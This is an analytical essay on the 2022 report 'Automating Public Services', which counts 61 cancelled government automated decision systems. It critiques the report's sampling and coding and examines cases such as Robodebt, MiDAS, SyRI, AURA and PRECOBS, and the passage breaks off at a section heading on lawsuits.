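# Why Governments Abandon Automated Decision Systems: The 2022 Report "Learning from Cancelled Systems"

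## How the report found and counted 61 cancelled systems

An automated decision system is a technical system designed to help or replace human decision-making. Anyone who has asked for medical advice by telephone in recent years has probably dealt with one. The caller answers questions, and software helps to decide what happens next. Governments use such systems to look for fraud in benefit claims, predict where burglaries will happen and estimate which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. Governments also abandon these systems, some before the first trial and others after years of use.

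In September 2022 the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, and the foundation Carnegie UK published *Automating Public Services*, by Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Harry Warne. The report lists 61 cases from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand in which a public body, or occasionally a company, paused, dropped or banned an automated decision system. According to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022), Redden led the research as co-director of the lab and assistant professor at Western University in Canada, which supported the publication. In *Governments’ use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, Redden called the report the first comprehensive overview of such cancellations across western democracies.

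Redden and colleagues had noticed that agencies in several countries were giving up automated systems while others were still adopting them. Many agencies adopt these systems when budgets are shrinking, and Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had warned that the technology could make it easier to cut services. Governments seldom tell the public where they use automated systems, and a cancellation is one of the few times when some record of a system's performance becomes public. Redden and colleagues say they wanted officials to know the pitfalls before planning, buying or piloting a system, and did not want to discourage innovation. In *Learning from cancelled systems*, an article written part-way through the project, Redden and Grant argued that much could be learned from people who had tried to introduce these systems and then stopped.

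### Method

Work began in February 2020 with a scoping review, a broad search to establish which cases existed. The team contacted researchers and civil society organisations in different countries, informally and by email, and asked them for local examples. It also ran keyword searches of press reports, government documents and organisations' websites. The team chose countries partly because it could read the sources, and partly because it wanted comparable cases from which British decision-makers could learn. About six months in, Redden and Grant reported more than 50 systems, and the list had grown to 61 when primary research ended in September 2020. Analysis and drafting took until January 2022 and the pandemic delayed publication, so even the newest cases were two years old when the study came out.

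For each case, the team wrote a short account, often less than a page, of what the system was for and why the agency dropped it. From these accounts, they listed the factors that had influenced decisions to cancel. They then went back through the material and counted how often each factor occurred, with some cases having several.

The scoping review had found cancelled systems in different countries in child welfare, fraud detection and policing, so the authors could compare countries within these fields. They chose four cases in each field for closer study. For these twelve cases, they collected court papers, audits, official reviews and press coverage, and wrote reports of 20 to 40 pages. They aimed to interview two or three people with direct experience of each system, or at least 24 in total, but completed only 23 interviews. For some systems, hardly anyone would agree to talk, so they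 relied heavily on published material.

The count of factors behind the cancellations draws on both the long case reports and the short accounts, so the evidence is uneven, with dozens of pages on some systems and a few paragraphs on most. Redden and colleagues do not give coding rules in their methods section or say whether a second person checked the coding.

### The counts

More than half of the cases, 33, come from North America. Europe outside the United Kingdom has 11, the United Kingdom 10, and Australia and New Zealand together 7. By area of service, justice (policing and law) is the largest group with 32 cases, followed by welfare and benefit fraud with 12 and child protection with 5. The other 12 are in education (4), immigration (3), finance (2), border control (1), health (1) and a smart city project (1). Facial recognition accounts for 17 of the 32 justice cases. In 16 of them,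 government agencies gave up the technology. In the other, Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against billions of photographs copied from the web, decided to stop selling its service in Canada.

The authors also recorded how far each system had progressed. Three ended during development, 9 after a pilot or test and 31 after implementation. The other 18 cases are pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, imposed before the public body concerned was known to have used the technology. Many of these are city bans on facial recognition. The authors acknowledge that police in some of these places may already have tried the technology through outside companies such as Clearview, in which case those bans would not be strictly pre-emptive.

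The 18 bans of this kind did not end any identifiable system. Without them, 43 systems remain, and public bodies stopped 31 of these, or 72 per cent, only after putting them to use. Redden and colleagues include the bans in the total, so their share is 31 out of 61, or about half. They also write that governments stopped almost half of the systems pre-emptively, and they treat this as a sign of careful administration. That figure depends on adding the 18 bans to the 12 systems that ended in development or after a pilot. Without the bans, the early cancellations come to 12 out of 43, or 28 per cent.

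Cancellations of systems already in use usually followed pressure or scrutiny. Of these 31 systems, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. The full list of factors for all 61 cases follows.

| Factor | Cases | Share of the 61 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Government concern about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Civil society critique or protest | 26 | 43% |
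| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The case numbers add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors for each of the 61 cases, because the authors could assign several factors to one cancellation. The percentages therefore add up to more than 100%. Doubts about effectiveness played a part in half of the cancellations, but the table doesn't show how often they were the main or only reason. Some factors also tended to occur together, and nearly every case with a critical government review also had critical press coverage.

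"Effectiveness" here means whether a system did what it was designed to do, in the judgement of the government or politicians responsible for it. Of the 19 instances of "legal action", 10 are legal challenges and 9 are city council ordinances against facial recognition or predictive policing.

Poor effectiveness was the most common factor in the cancellations, and Redden counts its frequency among the most important findings. Carnegie UK left this factor out of its press release, writing that cancellations had often followed community opposition, legal action or investigative reporting.

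### Weaknesses of the sample

Every system in the sample had been paused, dropped or banned, which limits what anyone can conclude about causes. If half of the systems still in use also fail to do what their designers promised, poor performance alone would not explain why some agencies stop using their systems and others keep them. Redden and colleagues cannot rule out this possibility because they had no surviving systems for comparison.

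The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* describes a 2026 study by Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto, who followed the development of an AI tool in Finland for nearly a year and a half. The tool was built on a large language model and was meant to help benefit claims specialists navigate scattered guidance documents. It was not accurate or consistent enough, but the project continued. The researchers identified nine kinds of justification that kept it going, including promised savings and the idea that setbacks are a normal part of learning.

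In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) later studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted abandoned. Of these, 24 had been abandoned and 16 remained in use, including Takaful, which allocates cash transfers in Jordan. In their analysis, the factors that mattered included a system's context as well as its design, such as how much the public knew about it, how visible the criticism was and which regulations applied. Their sample is limited too, because they chose cases partly for the amount of public documentation, and they suspect that some owners had further reasons, such as financial projections, that never appeared in public sources.

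The 61 cases also do not give a cancellation rate. That would require the total number of systems in use, and most of the governments in the study published no list of them. Redden later provided a partial list for Canada, a register compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) announced the register in April 2024. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that it then held 303 automated tools, 95 per cent of them in federal agencies. That total cannot be used to calculate a rate for the Canadian cancellations, because they date from 2020 or earlier and mostly concern police forces.

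The search method also affected which causes the team found. A keyword search or a contact in civil society will pick up a system that a newspaper exposed or campaigners fought, but may miss one that a department quietly shelved after a bad test. Media investigation and civil society critique are therefore probably overrepresented in the report's counts.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, suggest how strong this effect can be. They collected 91 cases of abandoned AI systems from a public incident database and 17 cases from a survey of practitioners, and coded both sets with the same categories. Five of the survey cases were projects that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 database cases (89 per cent) but only 3 of the 17 survey cases. Shortages of money, expertise or computing power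 contributed to only 4 of the database cases but 9 of the survey cases. The survey is small and reaches well beyond government, so its exact shares mean little, but the contrast between the two sets is still very large.

The stage of abandonment also differed. In the database, 85 per cent of the cases ended after deployment, while the surveyed practitioners named deployment as the stage for only one of their 12 abandoned projects. The 2022 study's figure of 72 per cent for late cancellations very likely has the same bias, since plans dropped at the design stage seldom make the news.

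This bias weakens some rows of the factor table more than others. Agencies tend not to disclose poor performance, yet it was the most common factor in a sample drawn largely from the press and civil society. A complete list of cancellations might well show it in a larger share of cases.

Some of the 61 cases are hardly automated decision systems, and including them may inflate the number counted as cancelled over concerns about effectiveness. Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system, paid about 150,000 civil servants late or incorrectly. It cost C$2.2 billion, although it was meant to save C$70 million a year. HealthSMART was meant to give hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria a common system of electronic health records. The state abandoned it in 2012, after its cost had grown from A$240 million to A$566 million. Both are a familiar kind of failed IT project, and it is unclear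 what can be learned from them about software used to score people or assess claims.

The entry on Chef, a Seattle software firm, is even odder. In response to protests by employees and activists, its chief executive announced in September 2019 that the firm would not renew its contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. No agency cancelled anything, and the report does not identify any automated decision that Chef's software supported.

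The unit of counting varies too. One entry covers twelve American cities that banned facial recognition, but the total of 33 for North America is correct only if each city counts separately. Five entries, including ones from New Jersey and New Zealand, concern Clearview's product. Similar decisions about one technology can therefore add more to the count than several unrelated failures. The list also includes both pauses and final cancellations. Brussels Airport halted its facial recognition in 2019, and the researchers could not establish whether it had started again. Chappidi and Singh were stricter, excluding 52 of 143 candidate cases because they involved no AI system or because the owner had only altered the system or brought it back.

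Redden and colleagues acknowledge in their methods section that their search may not have produced an exhaustive list, and say they wanted to learn what was in the public domain and easy to find. This is a fair response to the criticism that the list is incomplete, but it does little to support the reported share of cases involving each factor, because those shares depend on what sort of cases are missing.

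"Learning from Cancelled Systems" addresses causation most carefully in endnote 15, which states that desk research cannot establish with certainty all the factors behind a decision. A court order leaves little doubt, but the influence of press coverage is much harder to judge, especially in older cases, and it often works together with other factors.

Several of the short accounts show how hard it can be to establish why a system was cancelled. Ottawa's police tried a facial recognition system for three months and found some benefits, but did not continue using it and published no reason. Sunderland City Council did not renew a contract with the data company Palantir in 2019, and the authors could not tell whether the council had always planned to let it end. In Toronto, the Google affiliate Sidewalk Labs gave up its plan for a smart city district called Quayside after long public opposition,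 but blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Anyone who codes such a case has to decide how far to trust the official explanation. For the twelve case studies, the authors had fuller documents, and in some cases interviews, to check it against.

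## Systems dropped because they did not work well enough

Officials may call a system ineffective because its predictions are wrong or because it lacks the data to make useful ones. Or it may save no time or money, even if it runs much as its designers intended. Sometimes the problem is the contract, or a supplier's refusal to show how its model works.

### Wrong predictions

In 2014 Los Angeles County's child protection department tested a predictive risk model called AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), which it had developed with the software company SAS. The statistical model scored children already in contact with the department by their estimated chance of a "tragic outcome". The department ran it only on past reports of abuse and neglect, never on live cases.

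Redden and colleagues give AURA a false positive rate of 95 per cent, a figure they take from *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017), a blog post by the campaign group NCCPR. The county's own report to its supervisors, Nash's *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (2017), gives only raw counts. AURA correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and wrongly gave high scores to 3,829 others. About 96 per cent of its 4,000 flags were therefore false, but a false positive rate is the share of all the children not at risk whom the tool flagged. The report doesn't give the number of children AURA scored, so that rate can't be calculated from it and may have been far below 95 per cent.

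A tool's false positive rate can be much lower than the share of its flags that are false. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 families will suffer serious harm. A tool flags 80 of them, along with 10 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 990 families. Its false positive rate is 10 per cent, but 990 of its 1,070 flags, or 93 per cent, are false. The unharmed families outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. If the tool had the same error rates but predicted something that happened to 2,000 of the 10,000 families, it would flag 1,600 correctly and 800 wrongly, and only a third of its flags would be false.

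Whether 93 or 96 per cent is too many depends on what happens after a flag. A false flag does little harm if it only prompts a second look at a file, but it does a family serious harm if it sends an investigator to their door. Nash objected that so many false flags could overwhelm the department.

Illinois used its tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, on live cases. In 2015 the state's child welfare department hired the non-profit Eckerd Connects, whose commercial partner Mindshare Technology built the software. Each night Mindshare received the department's case records and gave every child reported to the abuse hotline a score from 1 to 100. According to the department, the score rated the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years. It drew on details such as the parents' ages, their criminal records and whether one of them had a new partner.

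Redden and colleagues rely mainly on the *Chicago Tribune*, which reported that the software had given 369 children under nine a "100 percent chance of death or serious injury". Most flags would be false because such harm is rare, but that doesn't explain a forecast of 100 per cent. A sound model would give even its highest-scoring children a much lower probability. Either the model badly overestimated the risk, or the score was never a probability and the alerts presented it as one. Eckerd admitted that the wording was confusing and said that caseworkers should never have received the raw scores, which points to the second explanation.

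Caseworkers complained that the alerts overwhelmed them. The software also failed to predict two deaths that caused public controversy. The department's new director, Beverly Walker, let the contract lapse in December 2017 and said the tool was not predicting any of the bad cases.

British police also scrapped a prototype, led by the West Midlands force, for predicting serious violence. Its reported accuracy was at first up to 75 per cent, and later 14 to 19 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how accuracy was defined. The lower ones probably describe the share of flags that were correct, because if one person in a hundred goes on to commit serious violence, a tool that flags nobody is right 99 per cent of the time.

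### Poor data

Some of the problems in Illinois came from the department's own records. People interviewed by the *Tribune* described files full of data entry errors in the cases of the two children who died. The department's system also failed to link investigations of one child to those of siblings or of other adults in the same home. A model that uses such files will miss warning signs however good its statistics are.

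The London borough of Hackney stopped using its Early Help Profiling System in 2019, and the main reason the council gave was problems with the data. The council had begun testing the software, made by the company Xantura, in 2015. It combined records on schooling, health, housing and family finances to score families. After two years of tests, the council began using it to produce a monthly list of 10 to 20 families who might need support. A spokesperson told the *Hackney Citizen* that the data had been more limited than expected and of variable quality, so the system's insights were not useful enough to justify spending more.

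A year earlier, press reports had credited the system's alerts with early support for 400 families and the system with saving staff time on research. These reports do not necessarily contradict the council, because the number of families helped after an alert does not show that the software chose the right families or that social workers would have overlooked them.

### No measurable gain

Burglars often strike again soon after a recent break-in and close to it. PRECOBS, a German program, uses this pattern to predict where the next burglary will happen. Police in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, in the state of Baden-Württemberg, tested it from 2015 to 2019 at an estimated cost of €500,000. They entered new burglary reports three times a day. The software checked each report for "triggers", which were details (such as the method of entry or the goods stolen) that had tended to precede repeat burglaries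 in earlier years. When a report matched and the area had a history of repeats, the software proposed an alert. If a human operator accepted it, local officers received a map and the best times to patrol, and the area counted as high-risk for seven days.

The state planned an outside evaluation from the start. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law studied the system's effect on burglaries and officers' opinions of it in both pilot phases. It found PRECOBS moderately effective in cities and ineffective in more rural areas. About half of officers supported the system and half opposed it. Operators liked the overview it gave them and said colleagues accepted their suggestions more readily when the software's output supported those suggestions. Other officers complained that alerts tied up patrols that could have been more useful elsewhere.

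It is hard to prove that burglary prediction software works. If a patrol scares off a burglar, the prediction looks wrong, and a fall in burglaries may be unrelated to the software. The state's interior minister, Thomas Strobl, ended the project because of cost, after the evaluators and the police concluded that the money would be better spent on other police work.

British councils also found that risk-based verification did not work well enough. The method sorts benefit claims into low, medium and high risk so that staff can check the riskier ones more closely. The Department for Work and Pensions recommended it to councils in 2011. Bristol used it from October 2014 until September 2020, then reported that it had not saved the expected staff time or made processing much faster, and had found "very few fraudulent cases". In North Tyneside, software supplied by the credit reference company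 TransUnion delayed payments by rating low-risk claims as high-risk. The software gave no reasons for its ratings, and in most cases council staff could not work out why a claim had been rated high-risk.

Changes in the benefits system also made the software less useful. Universal Credit, a national benefit, was taking over much of the housing support that councils had handled, so Bristol had far fewer new claims to sort. The council could also check a claimant's earnings and pension directly against tax data. Harrow stopped using the software in 2020, citing the move to Universal Credit and the complexity of the remaining claims. Some of these cancellations were therefore due as much to a change in the work as to the quality of the software.

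### Contracts and secrecy

In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and the call-centre company Affiliated Computer Services to automate applications for food stamps, Medicaid health insurance and other benefits. More than a million residents depended on these programmes. Governor Mitch Daniels cancelled the deal in October 2009 after complaints about long waits, lost documents and wrongful refusals.

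The contract called for faster decisions. According to Redden and colleagues, IBM's system and the call-centre workers refused help to thousands of people to meet its demands. Refusing an application was often quicker than tracking down a missing document, so the contract encouraged the behaviour that later caused the project to fail. IBM still expected the state to honour the contract. The two sides sued each other, and the Indiana Supreme Court eventually ruled for the state.

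Officials also can't easily correct or defend a model they can't inspect. Nash called AURA a closed "black box" that did not show how variables influenced the scores. A Massachusetts commission on bail reform rejected risk assessment tools in 2019 partly because defendants would struggle to challenge a proprietary score. It also noted that few defendants in the state miss their court dates, which made a tool for predicting absences less useful.

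Secrecy alone rarely seems to have ended a system. Los Angeles County already used Structured Decision Making, a set of assessment tools that social workers fill in by hand. Nash described it as another proprietary black box and reported that many staff distrusted it, but he advised the county to keep it, retrain its staff and press the developer for more openness. He had evidence that its ratings had some predictive value. In a California study, 49 per cent of families rated very high risk faced another investigation within 18 months, compared with 17 per cent of those rated low risk.

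### How far to trust the official reason

Redden and colleagues praise early cancellations, and Baden-Württemberg deserves that praise because it consulted its data protection officer, commissioned outsiders to evaluate the software and followed their advice. The cancellation of AURA deserves it too, because the test on old records exposed the system's errors before they could affect a family. Hackney is a weaker example. The council called its system a pilot, but social workers were receiving the names of real families, and the council had not told people it was using their data this way. Xantura had argued that the system would work less well if people knew.

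"It did not work" may also be the least embarrassing reason an agency can give for dropping a tool. A council that admits a tool was unlawful or biased invites complaints from everyone the tool scored. If it cites disappointing results instead, it can present the cancellation as prudent. Hackney's explanation did not mention privacy, although the press and local Liberal Democrats had raised the issue. In Illinois, the state's inspector general had found that the department wrongly treated Eckerd's contract as a grant, which exempted it from competitive bidding. The affair contributed to the resignation of the director who had introduced the tool, and gave his successor, Walker, a motive to distance herself from the tool.

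These motives don't make the official reasons false, and good evidence supports some of those reasons. Los Angeles County published its error counts, and the Max Planck Institute had no stake in PRECOBS. For Hackney, there is little evidence beyond a spokesperson's statement, and Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty determining the cause. For Illinois, they approached four people and interviewed none. The 31 cancellations linked to effectiveness therefore include both measured failures and failures that an agency only asserted.

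### What replaced the dropped tools

An agency that blames a particular product for a failure can still buy or build another. Spokane, in Washington state, spent nearly three years on SAFER, a tool from Washington State University for deciding whom to hold in jail before trial. The project failed because of staff turnover, software glitches and trouble connecting the tool to state court data. Officials then switched to the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler off-the-shelf tool that needs less data. In London, the councils' umbrella body kept promoting Xantura's predictive technology during the pandemic, after Hackney had dropped it.

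Los Angeles County is the clearest case. By 2017 its Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) had joined a state project to develop a transparent model, which Nash called a "glass box". In August 2021 it introduced a new tool, the Risk Stratification Model, in three offices. The department's *DCFS Shares Risk Stratification Pilot Insights, Data Online* (2022) presented it as a way to find families who could benefit from extra support. By June 2026 the county had extended the programme to 19 offices, although the last of them had yet to start.

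*Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses 292 pieces of information from the department's records to predict whether a child will enter foster care within 24 months of an investigation. Entering foster care is much more common than death or severe injury. In tests, 56.9 per cent of the children in the top tenth of scores entered foster care, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The model scored 0.830 on a standard measure of accuracy, which means that a randomly chosen child who entered care had an 83 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen child who did not.

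The new model therefore avoids much of AURA's problem with false flags, but partly because it predicts a different outcome, foster care placement. The department has a large influence on placement decisions, so the model's predictions may reflect the department's habits as well as the dangers to children.

The county has also changed how it responds to a high score. In 2016 an 11-year-old boy died, allegedly at his mother's hands, even though Structured Decision Making had rated his family high-risk in four investigations. Under the new programme, the county more closely supervises investigations that score in the top tenth and involve a child aged ten or younger.

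Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues report that after such investigations the rate of deaths and near-deaths was 23 per cent lower in the pilot offices than in other offices. According to Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, the analysis covered August 2021 to December 2023. This is better evidence than most of the cancelled systems had, but it is not independent, because the department carried out the analysis with the Children's Data Network, the research group behind the earlier state project. The comparison also tests the scores and the extra supervision together, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

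Since July 2025, some offices have also used low scores to identify reports that staff might close without a full investigation. The software flags low-scoring reports that meet further conditions, such as no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. In the first five months, it flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices. The danger is that the model may give a low score to a child who is at risk. Staff in all three offices said the software sometimes flagged neglect reports that did need investigating, typically because the model had given a low score to a family on whom the department had little history.

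## Systems stopped by courts, reporters and public protest

Outside pressure on a government system usually begins when someone discovers that it exists. Johnson and colleagues, who studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, divide the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. After discovery, affected people, researchers or lawyers gather evidence of what is going wrong and spread it, often through the press. They then confront the system's owner, who may ignore them or try to discredit them. If the campaign succeeds, someone with power over the system decides to end it. Campaigners often have to repeat phases, and owners held out for anything from hours to years.

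In Arkansas, an algorithm called RUGS cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid. Nobody in the state administration could explain the cut to one recipient, who asked for a return to human assessment. Officials resisted, but the state dropped RUGS three years later, after a court invalidated it.

Many of the cases that Redden and colleagues collected, especially those of systems already in use, followed a similar course. Reporters were often the first to reveal that a system existed. Press reports about Clearview led Canadian privacy commissioners to open a joint investigation, and the company then withdrew its service from the country.

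### Robodebt

The Australian government ran its Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits agency, Centrelink, had long compared what claimants reported with what employers told the tax office. Staff checked mismatches by hand and sent about 20,000 notices a year. After automation, the number rose to as many as 20,000 a week.

Centrelink calculates each fortnight's benefits from what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the year's earnings by 26 and treated the result as the person's real income in every fortnight.

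Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, when she earns nothing. She reports this correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In a simplified system, the benefit might be A$550 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and must repay A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

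Averaging income does no harm to people with a steady wage, but it produces errors for those who move in and out of work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Centrelink also shifted the burden of proof to claimants. Its staff had previously checked suspected overpayments, sometimes by contacting the employer. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. If they could not, Centrelink charged them based on their average income, and debt collectors pursued people who owed nothing. Redden and colleagues describe people who spent hours trying to reach a compliance officer and then could not get information about their own case.

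Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, but Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, argues that this safeguard failed because the government "gamed" it. Carney, a law professor, was a member of the tribunal and ruled against averaging in 2017. The government did not appeal such rulings, so no higher court considered the method, and Centrelink kept using it for everyone else. The tribunal corrected only 0.05 per cent of the debts.

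Legal aid lawyers in Victoria took the case of one claimant, Deanna Amato, to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded the case. The court declared Amato's debt invalid because an annual average could not show what she had earned in a particular fortnight.

In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation in 2021. The judge who approved it called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" and said its failings should have been obvious to senior officials. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging would need a change in the law.

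Lawyers used this evidence, which the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, to seek more money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

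Robodebt claimants should receive their compensation before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, parliament passed the law exempting the compensation from income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The litigation is not quite finished, because the class action's funder appealed in August over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

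### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The main developer, FAST Enterprises, had a contract worth more than $47 million. SAS, which also worked on Los Angeles County's AURA, supplied fraud detection software.

MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of their former employers and treated discrepancies, such as different accounts of why a job had ended, as possible fraud. It sent notices to claimants' accounts with the agency, not their personal email, so people who had stopped claiming could easily miss them. Anyone who did not reply within ten days automatically received a demand for repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. No other state's penalty exceeded one and a half times the amount. After a 30-day appeal period, the agency could seize wages and tax refunds.

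MiDAS falsely accused about 40,000 people in two years. The agency later acknowledged that no human had reviewed most of the accusations. Redden and colleagues cite state audits that put the error rate at 93 per cent and found that the agency ignored 96 per cent of callers. Some of the accused went bankrupt or lost their homes.

A university law clinic and other organisations complained to the US Department of Labor, and in April 2015 lawyers filed a federal lawsuit. The state agency stopped the automated accusations that September, shortly after its deadline for responding to the suit. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, credited the Department of Labor, but the lawsuit may have mattered as much. Redden and colleagues do not try to separate their effects. A settlement in early 2017 made human review binding, and the state legislature required it by law later that year.

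Ending the automation did not cancel the debts it had created. In March 2020 the law clinic's director told state senators that the agency was still pursuing nearly 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could claim damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### SyRI

Dutch public agencies used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to look for benefit and tax fraud by linking records on work, income, property, debts, education and pensions. A private foundation replaced names with codes and ran the combined data through a risk model. When the model flagged an address, the foundation restored the names, and investigators could follow up. The ministry kept risk reports for two years, and people did not know they were in one.

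In their overview of fraud detection, Redden and colleagues wrongly group SyRI with systems that automatically sent letters demanding proof of innocence. Their own case study describes a different harm, in which the state searched the private data of whole neighbourhoods without suspecting any particular resident.

Civil liberties groups, two well-known authors and the trade union FNV sued the state over SyRI. The union also held public meetings in two Rotterdam neighbourhoods where the city was using the system. Residents asked why the city had picked them, and local politicians questioned the mayor, who stopped using the system before the court ruled.

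The District Court of The Hague decided the case in February 2020 under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The article's second paragraph lets a state interfere with privacy only if the law provides for it, the aim is legitimate and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on privacy.

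The main problem was that the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so residents could not challenge a report and outsiders could not check whether the model discriminated against poor or immigrant neighbourhoods. Because the court did not rule that risk scoring was always unlawful, a government could try again with better safeguards.

The minister responsible, Tamara van Ark, did not appeal. She said that SyRI had not been effective or efficient, and announced plans for a new instrument. Press reports suggested that SyRI had found no new cases of fraud.

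The lawsuit ended SyRI but not the data linking that the campaigners had opposed. Parliament was already considering a broader law on data-sharing partnerships, the WGS, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". The law allows specified groups of public bodies, sometimes with private partners, to pool and analyse personal data to fight fraud and organised crime. The Senate passed it in June 2024, and it came into force in 2025.

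### Plans withdrawn before launch

Denmark and New Zealand abandoned two child welfare models before using them on families. Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children early by adding up points for their parents' circumstances. Mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment 1,000 and unemployment 500. The council needed legal permission to combine the data, and the national government proposed to extend the idea to other municipalities. Newspapers and academics objected to the surveillance of ordinary families, and the government shelved the proposal at the end of 2018.

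New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development had been developing its model since 2012. Researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan used benefit and child protection records to predict which young children would suffer abuse or neglect. In tests on past data, just under half of the children in the top tenth of scores had a confirmed case by the age of five. The ministry then planned to score 60,000 newborns and wait two years to see whether the predictions came true. In 2015 the minister, Anne Tolley, wrote that the children were "not lab rats" and refused to allow the study.

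Redden and colleagues praise the decision as an example of a government listening to criticism. Tolley objected to the study because officials would have watched high-risk children without helping them. This objection is serious, but the study was also the best available way to find out whether the model worked on new cases. Vaithianathan later built similar tools in the United States, including the one Los Angeles County now uses.

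The plans in Denmark and New Zealand became public early, because Gladsaxe had to ask for legal permission and the New Zealand researchers published their results. Critics could object while the systems were still proposals, whereas Robodebt's critics had to collect evidence from people already in debt.

### City bans on facial recognition

Redden and colleagues count 13 American cities that banned police use of facial recognition, usually after years of campaigning. Campaigners often cited a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, though Redden and colleagues describe these errors as misidentification. Wrongful arrests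 in the United States are more direct evidence that police matches can fail.

A later council can repeal a ban on facial recognition. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, just after the researchers stopped collecting cases, and in 2022 allowed its police to use the technology again for violent crimes. Police can also get round a ban. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which both had bans, had asked other police forces to run searches for them.

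### Who gets the credit

Los Angeles police used two prediction programmes. LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) gave people points for things like gang membership, parole and previous contact with police, and officers kept watch on the highest scorers. PredPol used the type, place and time of past crimes to choose small areas for extra patrols.

A community group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, researched both programmes and argued that they harmed Black and Latino residents most. It called for a review by the police department's inspector general, whose 2019 report criticised, among other things, how inconsistently officers chose people for LASER. The department suspended LASER that year but kept using PredPol until April 2020. The police chief said then that budget cuts during the pandemic had forced the department to drop PredPol, while the coalition credited its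 own organising.

The campaigners have a strong claim to credit for LASER's suspension, because it followed a review they had demanded. PredPol stayed in use for a year after the same review, so criticism alone was evidently not enough to end it. But a shortage of money does not explain why the department cut PredPol and kept other programmes. PredPol had become controversial, which probably made it easy to give up when the department needed savings.

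Johnson and colleagues define abandonment as a decision "from above", made by an owner, supplier or regulator, usually because of calls "from below". This fits Los Angeles, where the coalition could supply evidence and make PredPol unpopular, but only the police department or the city could stop its use. But the definition covers only systems dropped because of actual or potential harm, so PredPol would not qualify if the chief's explanation were the whole truth.

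Johnson and colleagues searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and looked for cases beyond the United States and Europe. They built a month-by-month timeline of each campaign from public documents and compared algorithms that owners dropped within days with those that lasted for years. Sixteen of the 40 campaigns took place outside the United States. Most of the abandoned algorithms were already in use when their owners dropped them.

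The study gives a good account of how campaigns unfold, but its cases are not a representative sample, so it cannot show how often campaigns succeed or how often agencies abandon systems without a campaign.

### Lawsuits and their limits

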